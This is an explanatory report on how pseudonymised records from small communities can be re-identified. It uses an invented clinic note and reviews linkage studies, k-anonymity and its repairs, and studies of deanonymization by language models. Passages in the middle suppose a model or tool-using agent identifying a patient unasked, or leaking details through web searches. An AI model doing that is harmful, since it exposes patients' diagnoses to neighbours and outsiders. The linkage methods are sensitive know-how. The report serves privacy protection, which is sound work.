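# Re-identification by language models in pseudonymised records from small communities

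## What does a pseudonym remove from a record, and what does it leave?

Pseudonymisation replaces a person's name and other directly identifying details with a code or placeholder, such as "Patient 7". Clinics, courts and researchers use it so that others can work with a record without learning whose it is. Re-identification means working out which real person a pseudonymised record describes. Researchers studied it long before language models, but mostly on structured data, such as tables of film ratings. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a language model can do similar work on ordinary prose, including online posts and interview conversations. The danger should be greatest where the details left in a record fit very few people, as they easily can in a small community.

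An invented clinic note will serve as the example. The clinic stands in a valley of 2,400 people, and a nurse there wants help summarising a patient's history:

> Patient 7. Woman in her sixties, retired schoolteacher, lives in the Tarrow valley. Stiff-person syndrome, confirmed in March. Stiffness worse since the winter. Fell at the school's centenary lunch in May, no fracture. Please review diazepam dose.

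Stiff-person syndrome is a rare neurological disease in which muscles stiffen and go into spasm. The clinic's own file on this woman also contains her name and patient number. Both are direct identifiers, details that point to one person by themselves. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that can single someone out when combined with other details. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) gives nationality, gender, occupation and place of work as examples.

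| Detail | Clinic's file | Note for sharing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Pellow | "Patient 7" | Direct identifier |
| Patient number | 40-2217 | Absent | Direct identifier |
| Date of birth | 3 April 1962 | "in her sixties" | Quasi-identifier |
| Sex | Woman | Unchanged | Quasi-identifier |
| Occupation | Retired schoolteacher | Unchanged | Quasi-identifier |
| Home | Tarrow valley | Unchanged | Quasi-identifier |
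| Diagnosis | Stiff-person syndrome | Unchanged | Quasi-identifier |
| Event | Fall at the centenary lunch | Unchanged | Quasi-identifier |

The placeholder replaces only the top row. The nurse also removed the patient number and made the date of birth less precise. The other details are unchanged, and they are the ones that one resident of the valley would use to describe Ruth Pellow to another.

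Such details can identify a person when combined. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a suit has a dog. Whether Patient 7 can be singled out in the same way depends on how many retired teachers live in her valley and how rare the disease is.

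The border between direct and quasi-identifiers also depends on the setting. EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) define a direct identifier as something that distinguishes a person from all others "in the given context" without further information. "Retired schoolteacher" describes thousands of people in a large city, but may function almost as a name in a valley with one school. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives another example in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, that of a patient whose occupation is "current President of State University".

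The diagnosis can help identify the patient, and it is also the private information that the pseudonym is meant to protect. A friend who already knows that Ruth Pellow has stiff-person syndrome can use the diagnosis to confirm that the note is about her. A former pupil who doesn't know about her illness can recognise her from the other details and then learn the diagnosis from the note.

### Pseudonymised, de-identified, anonymous

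The clinic keeps a lookup table that links "Patient 7" to Ruth Pellow's name, so that staff can identify her when they need to. Custodians, the people or organisations that hold records and decide who or what may read them, often want to be able to do this. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) describes a company whose app gives medical advice. Its quality-control division checks that advice using pseudonymised data. If a user has received bad advice, the division sends the pseudonym and a warning to another team, which can look up the user and pass the warning on.

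In everyday use, a pseudonymised record has a code or placeholder in place of the name. The definition in EU law is stricter, since it covers everything in the record that could lead back to the person, as well as the safeguards around the lookup table. According to the EDPB, pseudonymised data do not become anonymous merely because the custodian has erased the means of reversing the codes. Details that could identify the person, such as being a retired schoolteacher, are still in the text.

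De-identification is a broader term than pseudonymisation and means removing or masking anything that might identify someone, including quasi-identifiers. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* contains Safe Harbor, a US health-privacy rule. Under this rule, data count as de-identified once the custodian has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier and does not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS says that even properly de-identified data carry a very small risk of identification.

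Anonymisation, by contrast, describes a result. Data are anonymous when nobody can realistically tie them to a person, whatever method the custodian used. The EDPB requires the chance of identification to be insignificant in practice, not zero, and accepts that whether data are anonymous can depend on who reads them. A note may therefore be anonymous to a statistician in another country, while the woman who runs the valley's post office could recognise the person it describes. Custodians who say they have "anonymised" their notes may have done no more than the nurse did, and the EDPB warns them against using the word while people remain identifiable.

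### Naming a person, inferring a fact, singling out a record

Suppose someone searches the clinic's pseudonymised files for a retired schoolteacher in her sixties with stiff-person syndrome and finds exactly one record. The searcher has singled out a record without any outside knowledge, which the EDPB calls record isolation, but still has no name. The match also does not prove that she is the only such person in the valley, since a second retired teacher with the same disease might attend a hospital elsewhere.

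Attribute inference means deducing a fact that the text does not state. The note mentions a centenary, so the school opened about a hundred years ago. If only one school in the valley is that old, a reader knows which school held the lunch and can guess that Patient 7 taught there. This does not name the patient either, but it makes the next step, linkage, easier. Linkage means matching the record to another source about the same person through details that both contain. The school may have put photographs of the lunch on its website, with captions naming former staff. If the captions name four women and only one is in her sixties, the reader has probably re-identified Patient 7.

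A probable identification is enough to do harm. The EDPB counts an identification as successful if it is reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, even if it is not certain. A confident but mistaken identification also harms someone, because it attributes a serious illness to a different retired teacher.

Charpentier and Lison tested inferring masked details separately from naming the person. Their system took documents with the identifying details masked, searched a collection of background texts, and used a language model to guess the masked text. On Wikipedia biographies, it restored about 80% of the masked passages word for word when the collection included the original biography, but fewer than 10% when it didn't. They then tested whether it could pick the right person from a list of candidate names. They concluded that the risk of an attacker finding the exact name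 is fairly small unless the attacker has the original document or can narrow the candidates to a short list.

The second exception is the worrying one for the valley. A record's candidate pool is the set of people it could describe, and a place name can shrink that pool to 2,400 before anyone considers age or occupation. Charpentier and Lison's shortest list had 85 names, all patients in computer-generated clinical notes. They did not test real records from a small community, so applying their results to Patient 7's neighbours is an inference.

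### Who could make the identification

An outsider with a search engine starts with only the note. Everything else has to come from auxiliary information, which is whatever the person or model attempting re-identification knows or can find outside the record. The EDPB mentions posts on social media and online forums as possible sources. For Patient 7, the useful pages might be the school's website, the local newspaper or a patient charity's fundraising appeal. HHS describes a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. The press had reported the birth, so anyone who remembered the story could name her. But if Ruth Pellow's age, career and illness appear nowhere online, the outsider probably won't be able to identify her, however distinctive she is.

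A neighbour or former colleague has no such difficulty, because they already know that Ruth taught at the school, saw her fall at the lunch and perhaps wondered why. They can learn the reason from the note. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who might identify someone, and observes that they often know a good deal about the person but have little access to the data.

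One of the EDPB's worked examples depends largely on that last point. A research institute holds a table of patient data and considers who might see it after a leak. It leaves people familiar with the patients' lives out of its assessment because it judges the table extremely unlikely to reach them. This is reasonable for a distant institute but much harder to defend in the valley, where the clinic's receptionist, the pharmacist's assistant and the council clerk may all have been Ruth Pellow's pupils. An employee there can easily have access to the record and also know the person. HHS describes a case of this kind, in which a researcher employed by the custodian recognises a relative from a series of operations together with the patient's age and sex.

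The risk also depends on who pasted the record. The nurse already knows who Patient 7 is, but she may undo her own pseudonymisation three messages later by typing that Ruth is coming in on Thursday. A student on placement or a visiting researcher may have been given the notes precisely because they carry no names, and could ask the model to help identify a patient.

The model itself may also make the identification. Current models often write intermediate text before they answer, and there a model might combine the valley, the school and the disease to reach a name that nobody requested. It can draw on its training data and, if it has the tools, on what it finds by searching. Access to search is important because a retired teacher in a small valley probably appears very little in any model's training data. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motive, since people can identify someone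 by accident or through negligence. This seems to apply equally to models, since a model that is only writing a thorough summary may still identify the person.

### How such records reach a model

In the simplest route, which the nurse took, a professional copies case notes into a chat window and asks for a summary, a referral letter or a second opinion on a dose. These notes are mostly free text, and HHS warns that a doctor's narrative of a patient's history and lifestyle may give enough context to identify the patient easily. Follow-up questions add more details, and one about Patient 7's balance may mention her stairs, her dog and the daughter who visits at weekends.

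Software can send such details onward without anyone pasting them. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a medical system built from several models, a local model consults remote specialist models about a patient. To measure what leaks, the study uses another language model as an attacker. It reads all the messages sent to the specialists during a visit, combines facts from different messages, and extracts the patient's demographics, vital signs, presenting complaint, mode of arrival and number of earlier visits. The study compares these details with a registry of 205,504 emergency patients, about 85 times the population of the valley, and counts a patient as re-identified if ten or fewer people in the registry match. In this report's terms, such a patient has been narrowed to a small candidate pool but not yet named. The registry is de-identified, so the test could not expose any real person.

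Interview transcripts may also be given to a language model. Social scientists "code" interviews by marking each passage with its themes, which is slow work that a model can do quickly. A researcher who has interviewed the valley's residents about health care can replace every name but has to keep the stories, because they are the data. The AI company Anthropic published a set of interviews with professionals about their use of AI, and Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, re-identified some of the participants. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of re-identification by models with web search, Li did this by matching the research projects that participants described to their publications. The result does not carry over directly to Patient 7, because retired schoolteachers mostly have no publications, and her nearest equivalent is the page about the centenary lunch.

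The last route is a folder of notes given to an agent, a model that can open files and use tools by itself. A clinic manager asks the agent for a report on the year's falls and gives it web access so that it can check clinical guidelines. The agent then has every note about Patient 7 instead of one. The EDPB warns that linked records may reveal a person even when no single record would, because together they contain more attributes to match against other sources. The folder may also hold an appointment list, a letter to the school or, if the manager was careless, the lookup table. If the agent searches the web for the name of the valley and the name of the disease together, that query leaves the clinic and reaches the search company, even if the agent never finds Ruth Pellow.

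## Why are people in small communities easier to identify?

A detail shrinks a candidate pool by about the same proportion everywhere, but it leaves fewer people in a small community. The word "woman" rules out half of the Tarrow valley and half of any large city. It takes 11 such halvings to reduce 2,400 people to roughly one, and 21 to do the same for 2.4 million.

### Counting the people who fit

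Suppose that half of the invented valley's residents are women, 12% are in their sixties and 2% are retired schoolteachers. Multiplying these shares gives 0.0012, so about 12 people in every 10,000 fit all three descriptions. Patient 7's note also contains a diagnosis. If 1 person in 1,000 had the disease, the share of people who fit all four descriptions, p, would be 0.0000012.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give (1 − p)^(N − 1) as the chance that the person described in a note is the only one in a population of N people with those traits, where p is the chance that any given resident has them. The note shows that one such person exists. Each of the other N − 1 residents has a 1 − p chance of not having the traits, and multiplying those chances gives the chance that none of them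 does.

| | Tarrow valley | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2,400 | 2,400,000 |
| Women | 1,200 | 1,200,000 |
| In their sixties | 144 | 144,000 |
| Retired schoolteachers | 2.9 | 2,880 |
| With a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 2.9 |
| Chance that nobody else fits | 99.7% | 6% |
| Chance that a match is correct | 99.9% | 33% |

The last row comes from a second formula in the same paper, which simplifies to (1 − (1 − p)^N) / (Np). It gives the chance that someone who picks at random from the people who fit a record picks the right one. If three people fit, that chance is one in three, and the formula averages over how many people might fit. An outsider who found one retired teacher with the disease in the city, and didn't look for others, would pick the wrong woman two times out of three. In the valley, an outsider who did the same would almost never pick the wrong woman.

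The chance that nobody else fits the description depends almost entirely on the product of N and p. Without the diagnosis, the product for the valley is about 2.9, the same as for the city with the diagnosis included, and the chance that nobody else in the valley fits falls to 6%. The nurse could therefore protect Patient 7 considerably by deleting the diagnosis, but then she could hardly ask about the diazepam dose.

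Stiff-person syndrome is far rarer than 1 in 1,000, affecting roughly one or two people in a million. At one in a million, the city's figure also rises to 99.7%, so a disease this rare singles out a retired teacher almost anywhere. The size of the community matters more for moderately uncommon details. A hip replacement or a late divorce does little to identify someone in a city but may leave only one candidate in a village.

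Methods more complex than counting also correctly identify a smaller share of people as the population grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) model this decline in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. In their illustration, a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. They tested such forecasts on 476 curves, some from experiments with face photographs, location traces and writing samples. For populations ten times larger than those measured, the typical error was about five percentage points. They note that some techniques, including those based on writing style, have not scaled to large populations. A technique that fails in a city might still work among 2,400 people, although they did not test this on a village.

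### Details that go together

Multiplying the shares assumes that the traits are independent, meaning that having one doesn't make the others more or less likely, but Patient 7's traits are related. Retired people are mostly old and many schoolteachers are women, so retired teachers probably make up more than 2% of women in their sixties. If the true figure were 6%, the valley would have about 8.6 such women instead of 2.9. The chance that nobody else fits the full description, including the 1-in-1,000 diagnosis, would fall only slightly, to 99.1%.

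Other combinations of traits are rarer than the share of people with each trait would suggest. A retired schoolteacher aged 35 would stand out even in a large town. Illness can also cluster. A hereditary disease that runs in two of the valley's families may be many times more common there than nationally. The national rate would then exaggerate how precisely the diagnosis identifies one patient, though the diagnosis would still narrow the search to those two families.

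Rocher and colleagues' 2019 model allows for such links by estimating from a sample how common each trait is and how strongly each pair of traits is associated. When they trained it on 1% of each test population, on average about 7% of the people it rated as more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. The smallest test population had 7,108 people, three times as many as the valley, so the model's accuracy for a village can only be inferred.

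Rocher and colleagues also applied their model to the re-identification of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought a voter list for $20 and used it to find him in a medical file without names, as she recounts in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015). His date of birth, sex and postal code matched only one voter and one medical record. Rocher and colleagues estimate that these details gave her a 77% chance of having the right man. If the file had also shown that he had five children, her chance would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic details, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. Enough details can therefore identify someone even in a large population, and fewer are needed in a small one. The researchers remark that it would not take much to re-identify the residents of Harwich Port, a Massachusetts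 community of fewer than 2,000 people.

### Unique in the data, unique in the population

*Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* distinguishes two kinds of uniqueness. A person is "sample unique" if nobody else in the dataset shares their combination of details, and "population unique" if nobody else in the whole population does. Anyone in the dataset who is population unique is also sample unique, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Finding a single matching record in the clinic's files would show only that the person is sample unique.

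Custodians sometimes rely on the fact that a record can be unique in a released sample without being unique in the whole population. Rocher and colleagues imagine an insurer that publishes 1,000 records, 1% of its customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee with breast cancer. The insurer answers that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out, so nobody can be sure it is the employee's.

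This defence is weak in a small place. The N in the formula is the size of the population, not the size of the sample. Publishing only a few dozen of the valley's records makes it less likely that Ruth Pellow's is among them, but if it is, the chance that another resident fits it is still only 0.3%. The remaining doubt is mostly about who counts as part of the population, for example whether the clinic also treats people from the next valley.

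### Matching hospital records to the local news

Local newspapers print the names, ages and home towns of people hurt in accidents, and these details are useful for identifying people in records that omit names. Washington State used to sell a file of hospital stays for $50. The 2011 file had 648,384 records, which left out names but gave each patient's postal code, sex, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney searched a newspaper archive for people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults, and looked up their birth dates and postal codes in public records. Her program then compared each person with the hospital file and accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted. If no record fitted, it could try again without one or two of the details.

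Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, repeated the exercise with Maine's inpatient records and Vermont's emergency visits, where ages were less exact. They manually compared the remaining candidates' diagnoses with the news reports. They also made a version of each file that met the Safe Harbor standard and repeated the exercise on it.

| File | People in the news | Matched to one record | Matched after Safe Harbor redaction | Matches confirmed with patients |
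|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2011 | 81 | 35 (43%) | Not tested | 8 |
| Maine, 2010 | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) | None |
| Vermont, 2011 | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) | None |

Sweeney's abstract says that an independent third party verified all the matches, but her results section describes a more limited check. A reporter chose 14 of the 35 patients, reached eight by telephone and found that all eight matches were correct. This is good evidence that most of the 35 were correct, but if one match in four had been wrong, all eight would still have been correct about one time in ten. Yoo and colleagues contacted nobody and assumed that their matches were as accurate as those in Washington. Their total of 69 matches in Maine is also uncertain, because the two groups they describe add up to 61.

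In the Maine results, a record could be a person's only match and still belong to someone else. Of the 244 people, 47 matched exactly one record on age, sex, town, hospital and quarter of the year, but the injuries also matched in only 26 of those cases. Some people taken to hospital by ambulance are never admitted, so the inpatient file would have no record of them, and the record of a stranger of the same age from the same town might match instead.

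A larger share of people matched in Vermont than in Maine, even though only 1.7% of Vermont's records were unique on those basic details, against 53.6% of Maine's. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this is because an emergency file contains more of the people who appear in accident reports. Medical details also accounted for many of the matches, since only two of the people in Vermont's news fitted a single record before the researchers looked at diagnoses, and 16 did afterwards. A custodian who counts unique combinations of age, sex and place will therefore underestimate the risk if the record also describes an injury that made the news.

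The closest these studies come to measuring the effect of a small town is in Maine, where matches fell from 69 to 8 after researchers edited the file to meet Safe Harbor. They removed every town with fewer than 20,000 residents, which left 7 of the 694 places. But they also removed the quarter of admission and the dates of procedures, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from hiding the towns. The 20,000 threshold, about eight times the valley's population, is a compromise. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision*, HHS considered the US Census Bureau's minimum of 100,000, judged it conservative, and used two simulation studies to justify a lower figure.

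A match can reveal more than the newspaper printed. Ten of the 35 Washington records contained sensitive information such as venereal disease or drug dependency, although most of those ten patients were in hospital because of a road accident. Yoo and colleagues found a history of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder in the re-identified record of a student hit by a car.

None of these studies used a language model. The closest comparison is the work of a temporary worker whom Sweeney hired from an agency, who had no training in computing or medicine. Sweeney gave her five cases that the program had failed to match on all the available details. In two working days, using only what was freely available online, she found the right record for all five. One was a skydiver, and the original article gave few details about him. She found him quickly using other articles, which mentioned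 his age and that he lived in another state. A model with web search could plausibly work the same way, reading several accounts of one event and correcting the details as it goes.

Other attempts have produced mostly false matches. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* collects earlier results. In one, Kwok and Lafky compared 15,000 Safe Harbor admission records from a regional hospital with a marketing dataset of 30,000. They suspected 20 matches, of which 2 were real. In another, Elliot and colleagues tried to identify people in the UK's Labour Force Survey. When they used information from the web, 6 of their 50 suspected matches were correct. When they used commercial data, 14 of 50 were correct. Such low rates are expected when several people fit each record and the searcher sees only one of them.

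### A test on fifty homes

The hospital studies covered whole states. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, used data from a project that had measured pollutants in 50 homes in three Californian communities with about 3,000 adults in total. (HIPAA is the US health-privacy law that contains Safe Harbor.) One team tried to name the participants, and a second team, which held the real names, scored the guesses.

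The first team began by working out which community each record came from. The project's published papers gave the range of one air pollutant found outside the homes in Richmond, an industrial city. Ten records fell outside that range, and the team correctly assigned all ten to Bolinas, a rural town. They then compared each home's floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms with property records to find possible addresses. Finally, they compared birth year, sex, ethnicity and moving date with a list of residents from a data broker, a company that sells personal information.

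The researchers were most successful at identifying participants in Atchison Village, a cooperative of 450 homes in Richmond, where 32 of the participants lived. When the records contained exact birth years, as Safe Harbor allows, the researchers proposed a single name for 11 participants and were right about 8. When the records gave only a range of 10 or 20 years, they correctly named one. Earlier estimates, based on age, sex and area alone, had put the share of people identifiable in Safe Harbor data below 0.05%.

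None of the participants in Bolinas were named correctly, although 90% of its 530 properties had a unique combination of bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. The property records were ten years newer than the interviews, ethnicity didn't narrow the search much because most residents were white, and the participants made up a smaller share of the population than in Richmond. An outsider with poor auxiliary information may fail to identify someone even when only one person fits the record.

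Removing a place name may not hide the place, either. Sweeney and colleagues point out that when a small rural hospital releases records without postal codes, anyone who knows where the hospital is can guess where most of its patients live. Similarly, if the nurse deleted "Tarrow valley" from Patient 7's note but left the clinic's name in the header, a reader could still guess where the patient lives.

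### Readers who already know the person

Residents don't need property records. For the guests who saw Ruth Pellow fall at the lunch, the candidate pool was never 2,400.

Social scientists have studied this problem for decades because they publish long, detailed accounts of people's lives. They call it deductive disclosure when a person's traits make them recognisable in a research report that doesn't name them. The Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Keeping Things Private"* gives the example of a study of teachers that names the school district. Someone who knows the district could probably recognise individual teachers from their age, sex and years of service. Patient 7's note contains similar details about someone whose profession has even fewer members in the valley.

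*Internal Confidentiality* (Tolich, 2004) distinguishes two promises a researcher might make. External confidentiality keeps people outside the study from identifying participants. Internal confidentiality protects participants from one another, since they may recognise what others told the researcher in private. Placeholders mainly help with external confidentiality. Carolyn Ellis's 1986 book on two fishing communities on Chesapeake Bay contained no direct identifiers, but some residents recognised themselves and each other in it.

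An outsider may not notice which details are revealing. A data manager in another city would see "stiff-person syndrome" as sensitive and "centenary lunch" as harmless background, but the valley's residents could identify the patient more easily from the lunch. *The experiences of dealing with consequences of an avalanche*, an interview study of soldiers who survived one, faced a similar difficulty because the press had covered the disaster. The paper therefore reports fewer demographic details about the participants.

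In *Qualitative research with small connected communities*, Damianakis and Woodford (2012) define the problem of small communities by the relationships among members. By that definition, twenty people who attend the same support group for a rare disease are a small community, even in a city of millions. Damianakis and Woodford also describe tensions between confidentiality and producing knowledge at several stages of their own research. *Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology* (2024), a review of the field, identifies internal confidentiality as the main difficulty that researchers discuss in studying such communities. Its examples include families, prisons, hospitals and factories.

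It is harder to establish how often such recognition happens. Karen Kaiser, who wrote about deductive disclosure after studying breast cancer survivors, told Relias Media in *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent* that these situations are rare. She was talking about research in general, where most participants are strangers to most readers. In the valley, the people who handle a record often know the patient, so recognition should be more common there. But this literature relies mostly on cases and researchers' reflections and offers no rate to compare with Washington's 35 out of 81.

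A user who lives in the valley can also tell a language model what a neighbour would remember, such as who fell at the lunch, and ask whether the note describes that person.

### Harm to a whole community

Narrowing a record to a few people can hurt all of them. Sweeney and colleagues call this group re-identification and give two examples. If a record of lead poisoning could belong to any of a few addresses, all of those properties may lose value, although only one contains lead. If six of seven named people carry a genetic predisposition to cancer, each appears to have a six-in-seven chance of carrying it, including the one who does not.

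The same can happen to an entire village. Suppose the researcher who interviewed the valley's residents asks a model to summarise the transcripts, and the summary describes heavy drinking in "the Tarrow valley". It names nobody, and perhaps nobody could work out who said what. An employer in the nearest town may still hesitate to hire the next applicant from the valley, who may never have met the researcher. A larger pool of people who could match a record doesn't protect this applicant, because the damaging claim is about the whole group.

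Indigenous communities are especially vulnerable to this kind of harm because many are small and have distinctive names, and outsiders may already hold prejudices that a new finding seems to confirm. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research and later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. They sued, and Arizona State University settled in 2010. Besides their complaint about consent, they objected to what such studies implied about the Havasupai as a people, a harm that giving individual donors pseudonyms could not have prevented.

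Individual consent doesn't solve the problem. Hayfield (2022) argues in *Ethics in small island research* that ideas about consent are grounded in individualism and may overlook how communities work in places like the Faroe Islands, where people know each other in several roles at once. Ruth Pellow can agree to share her own record, but she has no authority to agree for the valley. A custodian could also replace the community's name, but some research depends on the location. The Californian households' pollution results, for example, would mean little to anyone who didn't know that a refinery stood nearby.

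## What does k-anonymity guarantee, and where does it fail?

A record that fits only one person is risky, but a custodian can make its details less specific until they match those of several other records. k-anonymity is the best-known test of whether a table's details are unspecific enough. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, calls a table k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times. With k = 3, each patient's row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least two other rows. The remaining columns, such as the diagnosis, can differ.

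### From raw data to k = 3

Suppose the valley's clinic wants to give a researcher a table of 12 patients. The clinic treats age and village as the quasi-identifiers. The villages of Ashgill and Brant are in the upper valley, and Coldwell and Dunmere are in the lower valley. Ruth Pellow's record is in row 4.

| Row | Age | Village | Released age | Released area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
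| 1 | 34 | Ashgill | 30–49 | Upper valley | Migraine |
| 2 | 41 | Brant | 30–49 | Upper valley | Depression |
| 3 | 47 | Brant | 30–49 | Upper valley | Asthma |
| 4 | 64 | Ashgill | 50–79 | Upper valley | Stiff-person syndrome |
| 5 | 69 | Ashgill | 50–79 | Upper valley | Type 2 diabetes |
| 6 | 73 | Brant | 50–79 | Upper valley | Heart failure |
| 7 | 31 | Coldwell | 30–49 | Lower valley | Asthma |
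| 8 | 38 | Coldwell | 30–49 | Lower valley | Epilepsy |
| 9 | 44 | Dunmere | 30–49 | Lower valley | Migraine |
| 10 | 52 | Dunmere | 50–79 | Lower valley | Lung cancer |
| 11 | 55 | Dunmere | 50–79 | Lower valley | Lung cancer |
| 12 | 58 | Dunmere | 50–79 | Lower valley | Lung cancer |

In the raw data, every combination of age and village occurs once, so k is 1. The clinic first generalises the ages, which means replacing them with broader values. Rows 1, 6 and 9 each still have a unique combination of village and age band, so k is still 1. The clinic then merges the villages in pairs, which produces four groups of three rows and raises k to 3. It releases only the last three columns.

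The researcher loses the most interesting pattern in the data. All three patients with lung cancer live in Dunmere and are in their fifties, which is young for the disease. Someone who saw this might test Dunmere's houses for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The released table shows only that the three patients are aged 50 to 79 and live in the lower valley.

### What the guarantee assumes

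An outsider who knows that Ruth Pellow is 64 and lives in Ashgill can narrow the table to rows 4, 5 and 6, but has no reason to prefer one of them. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) states the general rule that someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers can't pick out that person's record with confidence greater than 1/k.

Here k counts rows in the table, not residents of the valley. Sweeney would have preferred to count everyone who fits a row, but custodians can rarely do that, so she applied the requirement to the table. A neighbour who has seen Ruth in the waiting room knows that she is a patient, and for that neighbour the chance that each matching row is hers is one in three. If the outsider doesn't know whether Ruth is one of the 12 patients, the chance is lower, since the upper valley has many other people of her age.

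The guarantee also depends on the custodian having listed the right quasi-identifiers. Sweeney states this assumption explicitly and concedes that a custodian can't always know what each recipient knows. She leaves the remaining risk to policies and contracts. She claims that k-anonymity protects against direct matching with the outside sources the custodian had in mind.

A friend who knows that Ruth has stiff-person syndrome can find her row in the clinic's table, because the clinic didn't count the diagnosis as a quasi-identifier. *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (2013) points out that protecting against people who know confidential facts requires treating every column as a quasi-identifier. The clinic would then need three patients with stiff-person syndrome, which it will probably never have, or have to replace the diagnosis with a term as vague as "long-term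 illness".

### When a whole group shares a diagnosis

A neighbour sees a 55-year-old man from Dunmere leave in an ambulance. The neighbour can't tell whether row 10, 11 or 12 is his, but all three list lung cancer, so the table reveals his diagnosis. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues give nearly the same example in *ℓ-Diversity*, with two neighbours in a small town in New York State. They estimate that in a table with 60,000 records, three equally common diagnoses and groups of five, about one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis, exposing around 740 people. By the same reasoning, with groups of three, one group in nine would share a diagnosis.

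A mixture of diagnoses gives limited protection against someone who knows the patient. A former colleague who knows that Ruth has neither diabetes nor heart trouble can rule out rows 5 and 6.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity as a fix. It requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values in the sensitive column. In the simplest version, this means l different diagnoses. The clinic could merge all six of its older patients into one group with four diagnoses. But half of that group has lung cancer, so if the neighbour guessed that the man from Dunmere has it, the guess would still have a 50% chance of being right.

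A stricter version requires the group's entropy, −Σ p log p, to be at least log l, where p is the share of the group with each diagnosis. This minimum is the entropy of a group with l equally common diagnoses. The merged group passes for l = 3 but fails for l = 4, because lung cancer is too common.

Li and colleagues found that a diverse group can still reveal a lot about its members. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as possible, yet everyone in it appears to have a 50% chance of being infected. A group can also contain different but closely related diagnoses. If these are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, a reader learns that every member has a stomach disease.

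Their alternative, t-closeness, requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each diagnosis's share of the group and its share of the table. By that measure, the three patients from Dunmere are 0.75 away from the whole table, and the merged group of six is 0.5 away. Li and colleagues prefer a measure that also accounts for how similar the diagnoses are, so that three stomach diseases count as close together.

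"t-Closeness: Privacy Beyond k-Anonymity and l-Diversity" acknowledges that t-closeness restricts what a reader can learn about the connection between quasi-identifiers and diagnoses. A researcher who wants to know whether living in Dunmere is associated with lung cancer requests the data to study that connection.

These repairs also require much larger groups. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) reports that in US census data with k = 10, the average group had about 45 people. Adding l-diversity with l = 5 raised the average to about 450, and adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to about 1,300, which is more than half the population of the Tarrow valley.

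### Two tables about the same people

Ganta and colleagues mainly studied what happens when organisations release tables independently. In their example, an employer knows Alice's age and postal code and knows that she recently visited two hospitals. Four records in one hospital's table could be hers, and six in the other's. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer learns why she went.

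To test how often this would work, they drew two overlapping samples from each of two census datasets, with 5,000 people in both samples. They made each sample 5-anonymous separately, with occupation as the sensitive column. Comparing the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. Larger groups reduced these disclosures, but l-diversity and t-closeness didn't prevent them.

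Sweeney had described a similar problem for a single custodian who releases two versions of a table. Her solution is to base each new version on the previous one, so that no value becomes more specific. The clinic can do this with its own tables, but it can't control what a hospital in the next town releases about the same patients. Ganta and colleagues showed that differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise, withstands attacks that combine separate releases.

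None of these experiments used a language model, but an agent with access to a folder containing both tables could make the same comparison, because it only requires finding the diagnoses that appear in both of two short lists.

### Too many columns

The clinic's table has only two quasi-identifiers, age band and area, with two values each. Adding sex, five types of occupation and the month of the visit would create 480 possible combinations. Even if all 2,400 residents were patients, each combination would have an average of five people. One more column with five values would reduce the average to one. Each additional quasi-identifier forces the custodian to generalise more and lose more information, which *(k,ε)-Anonymity* (2017) calls the curse of dimensionality.

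Custodians can underestimate this problem by checking only a few columns at a time. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) examined the records of 476,532 students who took online courses from Harvard and MIT. The universities had aimed for k = 5, but they checked 17 sets of columns separately. Sixteen of the sets each covered one course and included the student's gender, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. The last set listed all the courses each student had joined.

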